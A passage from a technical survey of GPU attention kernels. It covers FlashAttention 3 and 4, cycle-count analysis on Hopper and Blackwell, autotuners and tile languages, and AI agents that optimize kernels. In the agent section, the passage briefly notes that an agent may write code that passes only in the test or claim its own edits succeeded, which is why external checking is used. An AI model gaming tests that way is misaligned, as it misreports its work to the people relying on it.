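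In version 3, two groups of threads take turns, so that one computes its softmax while the other uses the tensor cores. In one test, this raised the speed from 570 TFLOPS to between 620 and 640. Each group also starts multiplying its next tile before it finishes the softmax of the current one. Shah and colleagues measured each technique's contribution by removing it. In this test, the full kernel ran at 661 TFLOPS, compared with 582 without the overlap inside a group and 570 without the separate jobs for fetching and computing.

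With 8-bit numbers, version 3 came close to 1,200 TFLOPS, only about 60 percent of the H100's 8-bit peak. Matrix arithmetic is twice as fast in this format, but the exponentials are not, so they take a larger share of the time. The Blackwell generation brought the same imbalance to 16-bit arithmetic.

### Counting cycles on Blackwell

From the H100 to the B200, Nvidia doubled the number of 16-bit matrix operations each processor can do per clock cycle, from 4,096 to 8,192. Each processor still computes only 16 exponentials and reads 128 bytes from shared memory per cycle. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on attention by counting the cycles needed for one tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with head dimension d = 128.

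In the forward pass, the two multiplications take 4 × 128³ operations, which need 1,024 cycles at 8,192 operations per cycle. The tile has 128² scores, so the exponentials also need 1,024 cycles at 16 per cycle. The first multiplication reads a tile of Q and a tile of K from shared memory. The second reads only a tile of V, because its other input is in Blackwell's tensor memory. At two bytes per number and 128 bytes per cycle, these reads take 3 × 128² × 2 / 128 = 768 cycles.

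The backward pass has five multiplications, which take 10 × 128³ / 8,192 = 2,560 cycles. The exponentials again take 1,024. Shared memory is much busier than in the forward pass. Reading the inputs of the multiplications takes 2,048 cycles, writing an intermediate result takes 256, and writing the query gradients and reading them back takes 1,024, for a total of 3,328 cycles.

Putting Hopper's rate of 4,096 into the same formulas gives the left-hand column of this table:

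| Cycles per tile | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Forward: matrix arithmetic | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Forward: exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Forward: shared memory | 768 | 768 |
| Backward: matrix arithmetic | 5,120 | 2,560 |
| Backward: exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Backward: shared memory | 3,328 | 3,328 |

Matrix arithmetic was clearly the slowest part on Hopper, although the shared-memory figures for Hopper are approximate because its instructions cover fewer rows at a time and it has no tensor memory. On Blackwell, the exponentials take as long as matrix arithmetic in the forward pass, and shared-memory access takes 30 percent longer than matrix arithmetic in the backward pass.

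The paper's introduction gives a larger excess, 25 to 60 percent, and Nvidia repeats that range in its summary as the excess of exponentials over matrix arithmetic. The cycle counts don't support that range. But even with the two taking equal time on Blackwell, a kernel that alternated between them would keep the matrix units busy at most 50 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent on Hopper. Both limits exclude the other work in a softmax, such as finding the maximum.

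*Making FlashAttention-4 faster for inference* (Frye, Feng and Wang, 2026) provides some independent evidence for this picture. The three work at the cloud provider Modal, which added 8-bit inputs to version 4. By the formulas above, this should cut matrix arithmetic to 512 cycles per tile and leave the exponentials at 1,024. The kernel became at most 1.16 times as fast. They didn't identify the exact cause, but they consider the result consistent with a softmax bottleneck.

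### What version 4 changed

Version 4 computes some of the exponentials in software. The ordinary arithmetic units have time to spare, and they can calculate a power of two from additions and multiplications. (Any eˢ is a power of two with a different exponent.) The kernel splits the exponent x into a whole number n and a remainder f between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ is simple, because computers store a number's power of two in a separate field. For the rest, the kernel uses the approximation

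2ᶠ ≈ 1 + 0.6951 f + 0.2276 f² + 0.0771 f³

When x = −1.5, n = −2 and f = 0.5. The formula gives 1.4141, and a quarter of that is 0.35352, compared with the exact answer of 0.35355. An error of this size disappears when the kernel rounds the result to 16 bits, since the rounding error can be more than 40 times as large.

Only 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials go through the software path. A larger share would take too many registers, so the exact percentage needs tuning. Sending 25 percent through software cuts the hardware unit's time from 1,024 to 768 cycles per tile. This technique may soon be less useful. According to Zadouri and colleagues, the B300, an updated Blackwell chip, computes 32 exponentials per cycle, which would cut the hardware unit's time to 512 cycles without software help.

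A second change reduces ordinary arithmetic by skipping most of the rescaling. The running maximum only keeps the numbers within range, and it cancels out when the kernel divides O by ℓ, so a slightly outdated maximum does no harm. Version 4 keeps the old maximum until the exponential of a new score would be more than 256 times the exponential of that maximum. A separate group of threads makes any necessary corrections, so the softmax groups don't have to wait.

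The two tiles of queries still take turns, as in version 3, but each now has 128 rows. Each thread handles one whole row, so it can find the row's maximum without exchanging data with neighboring threads. The kernel keeps the two softmax groups from using the exponential unit at the same time. It also starts the second multiplication once three quarters of the weights are ready.

The main way to reduce shared-memory time in the backward pass is a Blackwell feature that lets two processors carry out one multiplication together. Each loads only half of the second input, which cuts the time for reading inputs from 2,048 to 1,536 cycles. The pair has to swap part of an intermediate result, which takes 384 cycles, but the traffic for query gradients then falls from 1,024 cycles to 512. Shared memory now takes 2,688 cycles in total, only 5 percent longer than matrix arithmetic. The pairing also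 halves the number of times that processors have to add their results to the same place in main memory, which is a slow operation.

Compared with version 3, the kernel looks like this:

| Part of the kernel | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a running softmax | yes | kept |
| Separate threads for fetching and computing | yes | kept, with a new group for corrections |
| Two groups alternating between softmax and multiplication | yes | kept |
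| Matrix instruction | WGMMA | TCGEN05 |
| Place where results build up | registers | tensor memory |
| Rows per matrix instruction | 64 | 128 |
| Exponentials | all in the hardware unit | 10 to 25 percent in software |
| Rescaling | after every tile | only after a large rise in the maximum |
| Source code | C++ templates | CuTe-DSL, a language based on Python |

The last row matters mostly to programmers. Compiling one forward kernel took 55 seconds in version 3 and takes 2.5 seconds in version 4, so they can try many more variants in a day.

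Some of the work in version 4 also speeds up attention on the older Hopper chips. In a model that generates text, each token attends only to earlier ones, so tiles near the end of a text take longer than those near the start. Version 4 starts the longest tiles first, so less of the chip sits idle while the last tiles finish. On an H200, a Hopper chip, this makes standard attention 4 to 8 percent faster, and 7 to 14 percent faster for models whose heads share keys and values. The team also added this ordering to version 3.

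### What the rewrites achieved

The best forward speed in the version 4 paper is 1,613 TFLOPS, or 71 percent of the B200's peak. (The team's blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, gives 1,605.) The papers use similar benchmarks, so it makes sense to put their results side by side:

| Kernel | Chip | Best speed, TFLOPS | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | A100 | roughly 95–155 | 30–50% |
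| Version 2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| Version 2 | H100 | 335 | 35% |
| Version 3 | H100 | 740 | 75% |
| Version 2 | B200 | at most about 450 | at most 20% |
| Version 4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The figure for version 2 on the B200 is an estimate based on an Nvidia comparison in which version 4 was 3.6 times as fast on texts of 32,768 tokens. Version 3 has no figure for the B200 because it doesn't run on that chip.

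From version 2 on the A100 to version 4 on the B200, the kernel's speed rose by a factor of 7.0, while the chips' peak speed rose by a factor of 7.2. Two complete redesigns thus kept utilization about the same and never raised it above 75 percent. They were still very useful, because version 2 would run on a B200 at little more than a quarter of version 4's speed. The step from version 1 to version 2, by contrast, raised utilization without using any new hardware features.

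### How long each version took

Counting from the first shipments of each chip gives these delays:

| Version | Chip and first shipments | First release | Ready for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A100, May 2020 | May 2022 (24 months) | in wide use by July 2023 (38 months at most) |
| 2 | A100, May 2020 | July 2023 (38 months) | about the same time |
| 3 | H100, October 2022 | July 2024 (21 months) | standard packages around late 2025 (about 3 years) |
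| 4 | B200, late 2024 | around July 2025 (about 8 months) | still in beta in September 2026 (more than 20 months) |

The delays for versions 1 and 2 are weak evidence about the A100, because both versions depended on somebody having the right idea. In principle, version 1 could have come out for an earlier chip. Versions 3 and 4 responded to specific changes in the hardware, and the wait for a first release fell from 21 months for version 3 to about 8 for version 4. Two cases are too few to call this a trend.

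The first release of version 4 was poorly suited to generating text. It divided its work among processors by query, and a model that writes one token at a time has very few queries, so up to three quarters of the processors could be idle. Frye and colleagues found it generally slower than version 2 on the B200 for small batches. In November 2025 they added a mode that divides the keys and values instead, a technique from the time of version 2. In their test, this raised the kernel's memory read rate from 0.83 to as much as 4.37 terabytes per second.

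More fixes and additions followed over the next five months. At first, version 4 could read stored keys and values only from pages the same size as its tiles. The Modal team added support for other page sizes in November and made it fast in January 2026, using a method from version 3. In March they fixed support for models with unusual numbers of heads, and in April they added the 8-bit inputs. Users who mainly needed fast text generation had to wait four to nine months after the first release, depending on the feature.

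It is hard to say when a kernel is ready for production, because the release labels lag behind actual use. The first betas of version 4 came out on 5 March 2026, and it had reached beta 32 by 23 September, according to the package's release list. In June, the latest full release from Dao's group was still in the version 2 series (Dao-AILab, *flash-attention fa4-v4.0.0.beta17*). The notes for that release, *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1*, describe version 3 as a beta "for testing / benchmarking", almost four years after the H100 first shipped. But people were using both betas. Nvidia notes that SGLang and vLLM, two popular programs for serving language models, can use version 4 to process prompts.

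Users had to compile FlashAttention-3 themselves until PyTorch's *Flash Attention 3 Wheels* announced the first standard prebuilt packages. Compiling could take more than an hour and sometimes crashed the compiler. The packages need PyTorch 2.9, released in October 2025, so they probably appeared about three years after the H100.

### The race with cuDNN

These delays apply to FlashAttention, and Nvidia's customers had another option. Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, also contains attention kernels, and PyTorch notes that it had a fast one for Blackwell early on. Version 4 beat it by a modest margin. In the forward pass it was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, even though that kernel used instructions specific to the B200. (Nvidia puts the largest margin over Triton at 2.4.)

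If the margin over cuDNN also holds at version 4's best speed, cuDNN 9.13 was already running at 1,240 to 1,470 TFLOPS, or 55 to 65 percent of the B200's peak. Users of Nvidia's library would then have already had most of the chip's attainable speed, and the redesign would have added 6 to 16 percentage points. The gain was much larger for Triton users.

By March 2026, about eight months after FlashAttention-4's first code release, the latest cuDNN had roughly caught up with it in speed. The FlashAttention team had published its code and worked with Nvidia's engineers, who put some of its techniques into cuDNN starting with versions 9.13 and 9.14. Programs that call cuDNN for attention could get the speedup by updating the library, without adopting FlashAttention.

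## Can compilers and autotuning make one kernel serve many chips?

The FlashAttention team redesigned its kernel by hand for Hopper and again for Blackwell. An older approach tries to avoid such rewrites by having programmers write the algorithm once and letting software find a good schedule for each machine. In 1998, R. Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra presented ATLAS, a linear algebra library that timed many versions of its matrix multiplication during installation and kept the fastest. FFTW, from the same years, did this for Fourier transforms by timing different ways to split a transform into smaller ones. Halide, an image-processing language from the early 2010s, let programmers write the algorithm and the schedule separately, so they could change the schedule alone. In 2018, TVM applied this separation to neural networks and added an automatic search for the schedule.

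### How an autotuner works

An autotuner starts from a kernel in which the programmer has left some choices open, such as the tile size. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2025) describes the procedure in Kernel Tuner, an open-source example. The programmer lists the open choices, the values to try and any rules about which values go together. From these the tuner builds the search space, the set of all valid configurations. It then tests configurations on the target chip, roughly like this:

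```
for each configuration c that the search strategy picks:
    compile the kernel with c
    if it fails or gives wrong results: skip c
    run it several times and record the time
keep the fastest configuration
store it in a cache, under this chip and these matrix sizes
```

An autotuner for the tiled matrix multiplication with 16-bit inputs might choose among tiles of C with 64, 128 or 256 rows and 64, 128 or 256 columns, steps of 32, 64 or 128 positions along k, 2 to 5 steps held in shared memory, and thread blocks of 128 or 256 threads. These choices give 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 216 configurations, but some need more shared memory than the chip has. By that limit alone, 148 fit on an A100, 168 on an H100 or B200, and 198 on Rubin. A search on the A100 would therefore miss 50 of the configurations that fit on Rubin.

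Autotuning time depends mostly on compiling. In an example in PyTorch's *Helion* (2025), which introduces a kernel language with a built-in autotuner, the tuner tried 1,520 configurations in 586.6 seconds, or 0.39 seconds each. At that rate, the 198 configurations for Rubin would take 76 seconds. A model with 20 matrix sizes would need about 25 minutes, since the best configuration may vary with size.

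Some kernels have too many possible configurations for an autotuner to test them all. PyTorch's *Accelerating Autotuning in Helion with Bayesian Optimization* reports that even a simple normalization kernel has more than 8 quadrillion configurations in Helion, and that testing every one would take about 100 million years. Helion therefore measures a sample and trains a small statistical model on the results to predict which untested configurations are in the fastest tenth. On the B200, this cut tuning time by 36.5 percent compared with Helion's earlier search and produced slightly faster kernels.

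Language models can shorten the search further. In PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds*, a model reads the kernel's source code, proposes configurations and receives their run times. It needed about 55 configurations and 39 seconds per kernel on a B200, compared with 546 and 261 seconds for the statistical method. The kernels were equally fast on average, though in 8 of 33 tests the language model's choice was more than 5 percent slower.

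*Warm Starts Over Fresh Runs* (2026), a talk at DevConf.US, reports that kernels lose 14 to 31 percent of their speed when a quick search from Helion's default settings replaces the full search. According to the same talk, developers could lose their cached results just by renaming a variable or changing a comment, which made Helion start over. A new chip also makes the old cache useless, but refilling it takes hours of machine time, while the redesigns of FlashAttention took months of expert work.

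### One attention kernel on an Nvidia and an AMD chip

Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica of IBM Research tested this approach on attention in *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (2025). They improved an existing Triton kernel, used a search to choose its settings, and ran the same code on Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI250. The search could take up to 24 hours on each chip, with about 80 percent of that time spent compiling. It tried 450 configurations for one model and text length.

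Their kernel has about 1,100 lines of code. The FlashAttention library for Nvidia chips has 69,197, and AMD's adapted version has 52,489. Programmers had changed more than 40 percent of the original library by hand to get good speed on the MI250. A plain PyTorch version of attention has only 29 lines and runs on both chips, but was 6 to 13 times slower than the libraries.

Across different batch sizes and text lengths, the autotuned kernel ran at 0.78 to 2.3 times the speed of the hand-written library for the same chip. Ringlein and his colleagues also tested a normalization kernel. On the MI250, it was on average more than 20 percent faster than code automatically converted from CUDA. On the A100, it mostly reached 91 to 98 percent of the CUDA version's speed, but only 60 to 90 percent for small inputs. They traced that shortfall to Triton's compiler, which missed some optimizations for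 16-bit numbers, so no choice of settings could have removed it.

When the best settings for the A100 and the MI250 were swapped, the kernel lost at least 20 percent of its speed. In the worst case, the A100 ran at 7 percent of the speed it reached with its own settings. Some settings didn't work on the other chip at all. The two chips come from different makers, so these results probably overstate the loss between two generations from the same maker. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (Yadav, Zhao and Kumar, 2026) summarizes earlier studies of hand-tuned kernels, which found losses of 20 to 50 percent after a move to another chip without retuning.

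Programs that serve language models made little use of autotuning at the time. Ringlein and colleagues found it in 7 of vLLM's 57 Triton kernels and in none of SGLang's 13. One reason is that requests vary so much. A cached tuning result for 32 tokens doesn't help with a request for 33, and users won't wait while the server runs a new search. In a follow-up, *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025), the IBM team tuned in advance for typical cases and condensed the results into a few if-else rules. One rule sets the tile of queries to 64 rows for long prompts on Nvidia chips and to 16 otherwise. Even these rough rules made the kernel up to 9.8 times as fast for short prompts on an H100.

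### What tile languages hide

An autotuner can only vary what the kernel's source code leaves open, and that depends on the language. In CUDA, the programmer decides what each thread does. Tile languages let programmers describe operations on whole tiles and leave more or less of the remaining work to software:

| Language | What the programmer decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| CuTe DSL | Tiles, their layout in memory, the job of each group of threads, the matrix instructions | Registers and final machine code |
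| TileLang | Tiles, which memory holds them, pipeline depth | How threads divide the work, detailed layouts |
| Triton | The calculation for one tile, and which tile sizes to try | Also which memory holds each tile, when loads start, how they overlap with arithmetic |
| Helion | The calculation, in ordinary PyTorch operations | Also tile sizes, the order of tiles, the method of reading memory |

Languages that hide more hardware detail make kernels shorter. According to PyTorch, attention takes 30 lines in Helion, 120 in Triton and thousands in CUDA. Hiding more detail also lets an automatic search adapt more of the kernel. For example, Hopper and Blackwell chips have the Tensor Memory Accelerator for bulk copying. A Triton programmer who wants to use it has to rewrite the way the kernel reads memory, but Helion generates versions with and without it from the same source code and times both.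 CuTe DSL hides the least of the four and works only on Nvidia chips, but it gives experts the control they needed for FlashAttention-4.

Red Hat's *From hand-tuned to generated* (2026) compared several of these tools on four unnamed GPUs from two makers, two consumer models and two data-center models. The tests covered matrix multiplication, normalization, and a matrix multiplication fused with the simple operations that follow it. PyTorch's built-in compiler, which needs no kernel code, matched or beat hand-written Triton at matrix multiplication on all four chips. Helion was often the fastest, and on one data-center chip its normalization kernel moved data about 60 percent faster than the Triton one. But its full set of searches took hours, and on one consumer chip its fused kernel reached only 27 TFLOPS while the others got more than 150. Two of the 852 tests gave wrong results, both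 with Helion on very small matrices.

Red Hat recommends the PyTorch compiler as a starting point for most teams. The hand-written kernels in its comparison were lightly adapted tutorial code, which Red Hat chose because most engineers start from such code. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how close any of the tools came to a chip's limits.

Yadav and colleagues used a harder standard, Nvidia's own matrix library cuBLAS. They autotuned one Triton kernel over 18 configurations on three chips. They measured 92 to 101 percent of cuBLAS's speed on the RTX PRO 6000 (a workstation version of Blackwell), 76 to 98 percent on an H100, and 62 to 70 percent on the B200. The same source code ran on all three, but it lagged most on the B200, which has the fastest tensor cores. These figures are for Triton 3.3 and 3.4, and newer versions may do better.

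The study focused mainly on cuTile, Nvidia's tile language. A 60-line cuTile attention kernel reached 1,007 TFLOPS on the B200, 2.5 times the speed of FlashAttention-2, though FlashAttention-2 dates from the A100 era. On the RTX PRO 6000, the same cuTile kernel ran at only 53 percent of FlashAttention-2's speed. Nvidia's *Stability* states that a program in Tile IR, the intermediate format behind cuTile, can run on every supported chip, and since March 2026 these have included the older Ampere and Ada generations. But this guarantee covers what the program computes rather than how fast it runs, and a chip that lacks some feature may need a slower substitute.

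### Nvidia's favorite schedule on AMD chips

Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues (2025), in *HipKittens*, examined which parts of a fast Nvidia kernel also work well on AMD chips. Some of them had helped write ThunderKittens, a library of tile operations for Nvidia GPUs, and HipKittens is its counterpart for AMD. They found that tiles work well on both, and that a programmer can load, multiply and add them with much the same commands. The library has to do more internally on AMD, because each matrix instruction there spreads a tile over the threads in its own way, while Nvidia's instructions all follow one basic pattern.

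Warp specialization, the usual way to overlap loading with arithmetic in fast Nvidia kernels, did not carry over to AMD's MI355X. It assigns some groups of threads to fetch data and others to compute, as in FlashAttention-3. Nvidia chips can reassign most of the fetching groups' registers to the computing groups. The MI355X divides its registers equally among all groups, so with 4 groups fetching and 8 computing, a third of the registers go to groups that do no arithmetic. That leaves less room for the running total, so the kernel has to use smaller tiles. Hu and colleagues measured the effect by multiplying two 16-bit matrices, each with 8,192 rows and columns. The last column gives the operations per byte of input that a thread block loads, which follows from the tile size.

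| Groups fetching | Groups computing | Tile of C | TFLOPS | Operations per byte loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 128 × 256 | 893 | 85 |
| 4 | 12 | 192 × 256 | 1,278 | 110 |
| 0 | 8 | 192 × 256 | 1,281 | 110 |
| 0 | 8 | 256 × 256 | 1,610 | 128 |

The middle two rows have the same tile size and almost the same speed, though only one uses fetching groups. Warp specialization itself therefore barely slows the kernel, and the loss comes from the smaller tiles.

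In the fastest version, every group does both jobs. The groups work in pairs, with one computing while the other fetches its next data, and then they swap. This schedule matched AMD's hand-written assembly code for matrix multiplication and the forward pass of attention. For the backward pass, a finer mix of loading and arithmetic was 22 percent faster, but its main loop took 989 lines instead of 331. Compilers did much worse. HipKittens was 1.3 to 3.0 times as fast as the Triton compiler's code at 16-bit matrix multiplication.

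AMD has since changed the size of thread groups, the registers and the shared memory in the MI455X. The tile operations should still work on that chip too, but someone will have to work out again which schedule is best.

### When the right version isn't in the search space

Autotuning can only find schedules that the kernel and its compiler can produce. IBM's first Triton kernel for vLLM reached only 19.7 percent of FlashAttention-3's performance on an H100. Ringlein and colleagues then redesigned it to handle several queries together when they share keys and values, split long texts among processors, and always launch the same number of thread blocks. With these changes and tuned settings, it reached 98.6 to 105.9 percent. The same redesign also improved performance on AMD's MI300, and vLLM made the kernel its default for AMD chips. The test favored Triton, however, because it measured a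 server generating text for one user, which depends mostly on memory bandwidth and hardly on the H100's new matrix instructions.

Another kernel was tuned without such a redesign. PyTorch's *Portable Paged Attention in Helion* describes rewriting one of IBM's Triton kernels in Helion, which reduced it from 295 lines to 133. Tuning it for 72 cases took 10 hours in quick mode and 25 in full mode. On an H100, the Helion version generated text at 132 to 153 percent of the Triton kernel's speed, but on AMD's MI300X it processed prompts at only 13 to 75 percent. It splits the work by request and by head but doesn't divide the queries of a long prompt among processors, a weakness that FlashAttention also had in version 1. In one case the tuner went through 5,353 configurations, but none of them could have changed how the kernel divided the work.

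The compiler kept FlexAttention from running fast on Blackwell. When PyTorch introduced the tool, its Triton kernels ran at about 80 percent of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper, but they later fell further behind there, and further still on Blackwell. Fully tuning their settings did not close the gap on Blackwell. A fast attention kernel for Blackwell gives different jobs to different groups of threads, and PyTorch could not express this in its Triton version.

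The newer version for Hopper and Blackwell builds on FlashAttention-4, but users still describe their variant of attention in a few lines of Python. PyTorch's compiler translates those lines into CuTe DSL and inserts them into the kernel at the point where the scores are in registers. On a B200, this made the forward pass 1.4 to 2.1 times as fast for models in which each token attends only to nearby ones. The users' code carried over to the new chip because experts had rewritten everything underneath it. All other chips still use the Triton version.

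Guan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this problem compiler catch-up in *TLX*. The more hardware detail a language hides, the more its compiler has to do when a chip offers a new way to organize work. They note that the number of threads that work together on one tensor-core instruction has grown from 8 on Nvidia's Volta chips to 32 on Ampere, 128 on Hopper and a pair of thread blocks on Blackwell. Triton programs describe one sequence of steps for a whole thread block, which suits these chips less with each generation. TLX, an extension of Triton from Meta and the University of California, San Diego, lets programmers assign jobs to groups of threads themselves, while Triton handles the rest. Meta already uses TLX kernels in production.

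TVM, once known for automatic search, has also given programmers more control. Apache TVM (2026) presents a design in which programmers specify which memory holds each tile and which threads carry out an operation.

Structural changes to a kernel can become settings once the compiler supports them. In early 2025, Nvidia wrote that Triton's matrix kernels still had low utilization on Blackwell when the k dimension was small, and that it expected automatic warp specialization in the compiler to fix this eventually. More tuning time doesn't help until compiler engineers build such a feature. After that, an autotuner can switch it on and off like any other setting, and every kernel in the language can use it without a rewrite. Helion's search already includes a setting for warp specialization.

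### A language model in place of the compiler

If the compiler limits kernel performance, a language model might do its job instead. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) gave Triton kernels to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had it write PTX, Nvidia's intermediate language, directly. Their software compiles each attempt, tests it on random inputs, measures its speed and returns the results to the model, which tries to improve its code. They compared the model's code with the output of Triton's own compiler after autotuning on the same chip.

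They ran twelve common kernels on three generations of Nvidia chips. The model used the newest matrix instructions on each, but how much it gained on matrix multiplication depended on the chip and the number format:

| Matrix multiplication, speed relative to Triton | L40S (Ada) | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 1.0 | 0.83 | about 1.0 |
| 8-bit | 1.15 | 1.61 | about 1.0 |

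Simple operations that handle one number at a time came within about 1 percent of Triton's performance, as expected, because memory bandwidth limits them. Convolutions, which slide a small window over the input, became 1.17 to 2.23 times as fast. A search cost less than $1.50 for most simple kernels and $5 to $12 for convolutions and matrix multiplications.

On the B200, Costa and colleagues also tested ten kernels from recent research papers. The largest speedup, 3.34 times, was on a kernel for one-bit weights, where the model found a way to unpack the weights directly into the form the tensor cores need. Attention became 1.08 to 1.37 times as fast across five runs. The fastest version gave each thread a complete row of scores, as FlashAttention-4 does, so the model may have learned the idea from published code. FlashAttention-4 itself has a larger speedup over Triton.

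This ability is recent. On 16-bit matrix multiplication under the same conditions, GPT-5.4 reached 73 percent of Triton's speed and GPT-5.5 reached 87 percent. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match Triton.

The model's output is even more specific to one chip than an ordinary kernel, because Costa and colleagues fix the matrix sizes as well as the target. The Triton source code lasts longer, since the model can produce new PTX from it for the next chip. Somebody then has to check the new code. Random tests can miss errors, so the team also used Volta, a program that can prove two kernels equivalent (apart from rounding). The original Volta doesn't cover the instructions that arrived with Hopper and Blackwell, so a new chip can still mean waiting for an updated verifier. When the model had to produce code that the original Volta could check, its matrix multiplication on the B200 fell to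 24 percent of Triton's speed. After the team added the new instructions, Volta could verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten from recent papers.

Costa and colleagues expect their method to be most useful for new chips that have no good compiler yet. They haven't shown this, since even the B200 had been shipping for more than a year and a half and had published kernels to learn from. Hazy Research, the lab behind HipKittens, had a similar experience with AI agents. Its *Retire the Abstractions* (2026) reports that agents quickly produce excellent matrix kernels, but that the lab's researchers still have to tell them which PTX instructions to use and how to divide the jobs among groups of threads.

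## How well do AI agents optimize kernels for new chips?

On Nvidia's Hopper chips, AI agents have matched the best expert libraries on several important operations. On Blackwell, the strongest model beat a set of expert kernels without help, but most others fell well short and often did not use the chip's new instructions. Published speedups depend heavily on the baseline, so they are a poor measure of how well agents optimize kernels. One agent's kernel was 291 times as fast as a PyTorch program for the same task, but only 1.13 times as fast as an optimized one.

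### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results. Most kernel agents work in much the same way. The loop below simplifies the one that Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArc*, describe for their system:

```
best = a kernel that works
repeat until time or money runs out:
    study the profile of best and guess what limits its speed
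    edit the code to test that guess
    if it doesn't compile: read the error and try again
    if any result is wrong: read the error and try again
    time the new kernel on the target chip
    if it is faster: best = new kernel
    else: go back to best and note what failed
```

A profile records how busy each part of the chip was while the kernel ran. In KernelArc, the agent only proposes changes, and an ordinary program checks and times them, so the agent can't declare its own edit a success. After several attempts without progress, KernelArc prompts the agent to try a different algorithm, language or data layout. It can also run several agents in parallel that share notes on what worked and what failed.

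Compiling, running and profiling take up most of the time in this loop. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) timed one run of 40 attempts at Nvidia. These steps took about 79 percent of the time, and the language model took the rest.

Unlike an autotuner, which is limited to the choices the programmer left open, an agent can rewrite any part of the code. It can merge two operations into one kernel, switch to a library call, or assign loading and computing to separate groups of threads. The Helion attention kernel that was slow on long prompts needed a change of this kind. But an agent can also write code that gives wrong results, or that gives correct results only in the test.

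### Expert speed on Hopper

Kundu and colleagues gave one agent eight hours to write a 16-bit multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices for the H100. It began with a textbook kernel and kept 17 improvements along the way. These were the main stages:

| Stage | Speed, TFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Textbook kernel | 4.6 |
| More reuse of data, still without tensor cores | 19 |
| Tensor cores, bulk copying, larger tiles, overlapped loading | 541 |
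| Separate groups of threads for loading and computing | 617 |
| Faster output and shorter waits | 720 |
| Caching between calls, better use of the chip's cache, other refinements | 766 |
| Nvidia's cuBLAS, for comparison | 742 |

The final kernel reached 77 percent of the chip's peak and was 3.2 percent faster than cuBLAS. Nobody edited the agent's code, but the agent had a detailed playbook for Hopper that listed the techniques in the order they build on each other, with the requirements for each, the profiler readings to aim for and the usual mistakes. The agent still had to write and debug the code, choose the tile sizes and combine the techniques. It also found some of the last refinements itself.

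The 24 TFLOPS lead over cuBLAS is less impressive than it looks, because the last 46 TFLOPS came from refinements that included keeping a transposed copy of a matrix between calls. That only helps a program that multiplies by the same matrix repeatedly. Kundu and colleagues say the result doesn't show a faster multiplication than Nvidia's, and they tested only one matrix size.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5 produced the 766 TFLOPS kernel, at the highest cost of the eight models tested. Kimi K3 passed 700 TFLOPS after a few dollars of use and leveled off near 718. Each model had only one run, so small differences between them mean little.

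A second system came close to expert speed on more operations. *Ave* (2026) tested it on an H200 with five configurations each of matrix multiplication, attention and a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of many "expert" networks. On average, the agent's kernels ran at 98, 100 and 99 percent of the speed of cuBLASLt, FlashAttention-3 and DeepGEMM, three of the strongest libraries for these operations. By then Hopper, the H200's architecture, had been shipping for more than three years and the source code of FlashAttention-3 and DeepGEMM was public, whereas an agent working on a brand-new chip has no such examples.

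### A smaller language and a computed speed limit

Hari and colleagues tried to get more out of each attempt. Their first idea was a compact language called μCUTLASS, in which the agent specifies the operation, tile shape, number format and a few other choices. A compiler checks that the choices are compatible and writes the long CUTLASS code. Most programs take 10 to 20 lines, and the whole grammar fits in the prompt.

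Their second idea was to tell the agent how fast the kernel could be. They estimated the operations and memory traffic for each problem and used the roofline model to find the shortest possible running time, which they call the speed of light. The agent should try bold changes when the kernel is far from this limit, and make small changes or stop when it is close.

They tested both ideas on an H100 with 59 problems from KernelBench, a widely used collection of PyTorch programs for agents to speed up. Each agent had 40 attempts per problem. The table gives the geometric mean of speed relative to PyTorch, so a kernel twice as fast as PyTorch cancels out one half as fast.

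| Model | Ordinary CUDA code | With μCUTLASS | With μCUTLASS and the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04 | 2.85 | no further gain |

The weakest model gained the most because it had been failing at the details of CUDA, not at choosing a strategy. With both the language and the speed limit, GPT-5 slightly outperformed GPT-5.2 with neither. Once GPT-5.2 had the language, adding the speed limit didn't improve its results, but it still helped in deciding when to stop. Hari and colleagues replayed their logs with rules for stopping early and found that the rules would have saved 19 to 43 percent of the tokens while keeping at least 95 percent of the speedup.

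μCUTLASS also moves some of the work for a new chip back to people. The team tested its compiler on Ampere and Hopper. Before agents could use it for a chip with different matrix instructions, somebody would have to add those instructions to the compiler, perhaps with an agent's help. This is the same wait for the compiler that Triton users had on Blackwell.

### New instructions and few examples

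Language models learn to write kernels partly from published code, and the newest chips have the least of it. *KernelBenchX* (2026) notes that published code also rarely comes with measured speeds. A model can therefore learn what a fast kernel looks like without learning why it is fast or on which chips.

*PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same tasks on an H100 and a B200. The models had to write the kernels in CUDA and PTX, without Nvidia's libraries, with eight attempts per run. Each model received a guide of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens to the chip's instructions. The table shows the percentage of attempts that both gave correct results and used the chip's specialized instructions for matrix arithmetic or bulk copying.

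| Model | Matrix multiplication, H100 → B200 | Attention forward, H100 → B200 | Attention backward, H100 → B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95 → 80 | 91 → 39 | 79 → 10 |
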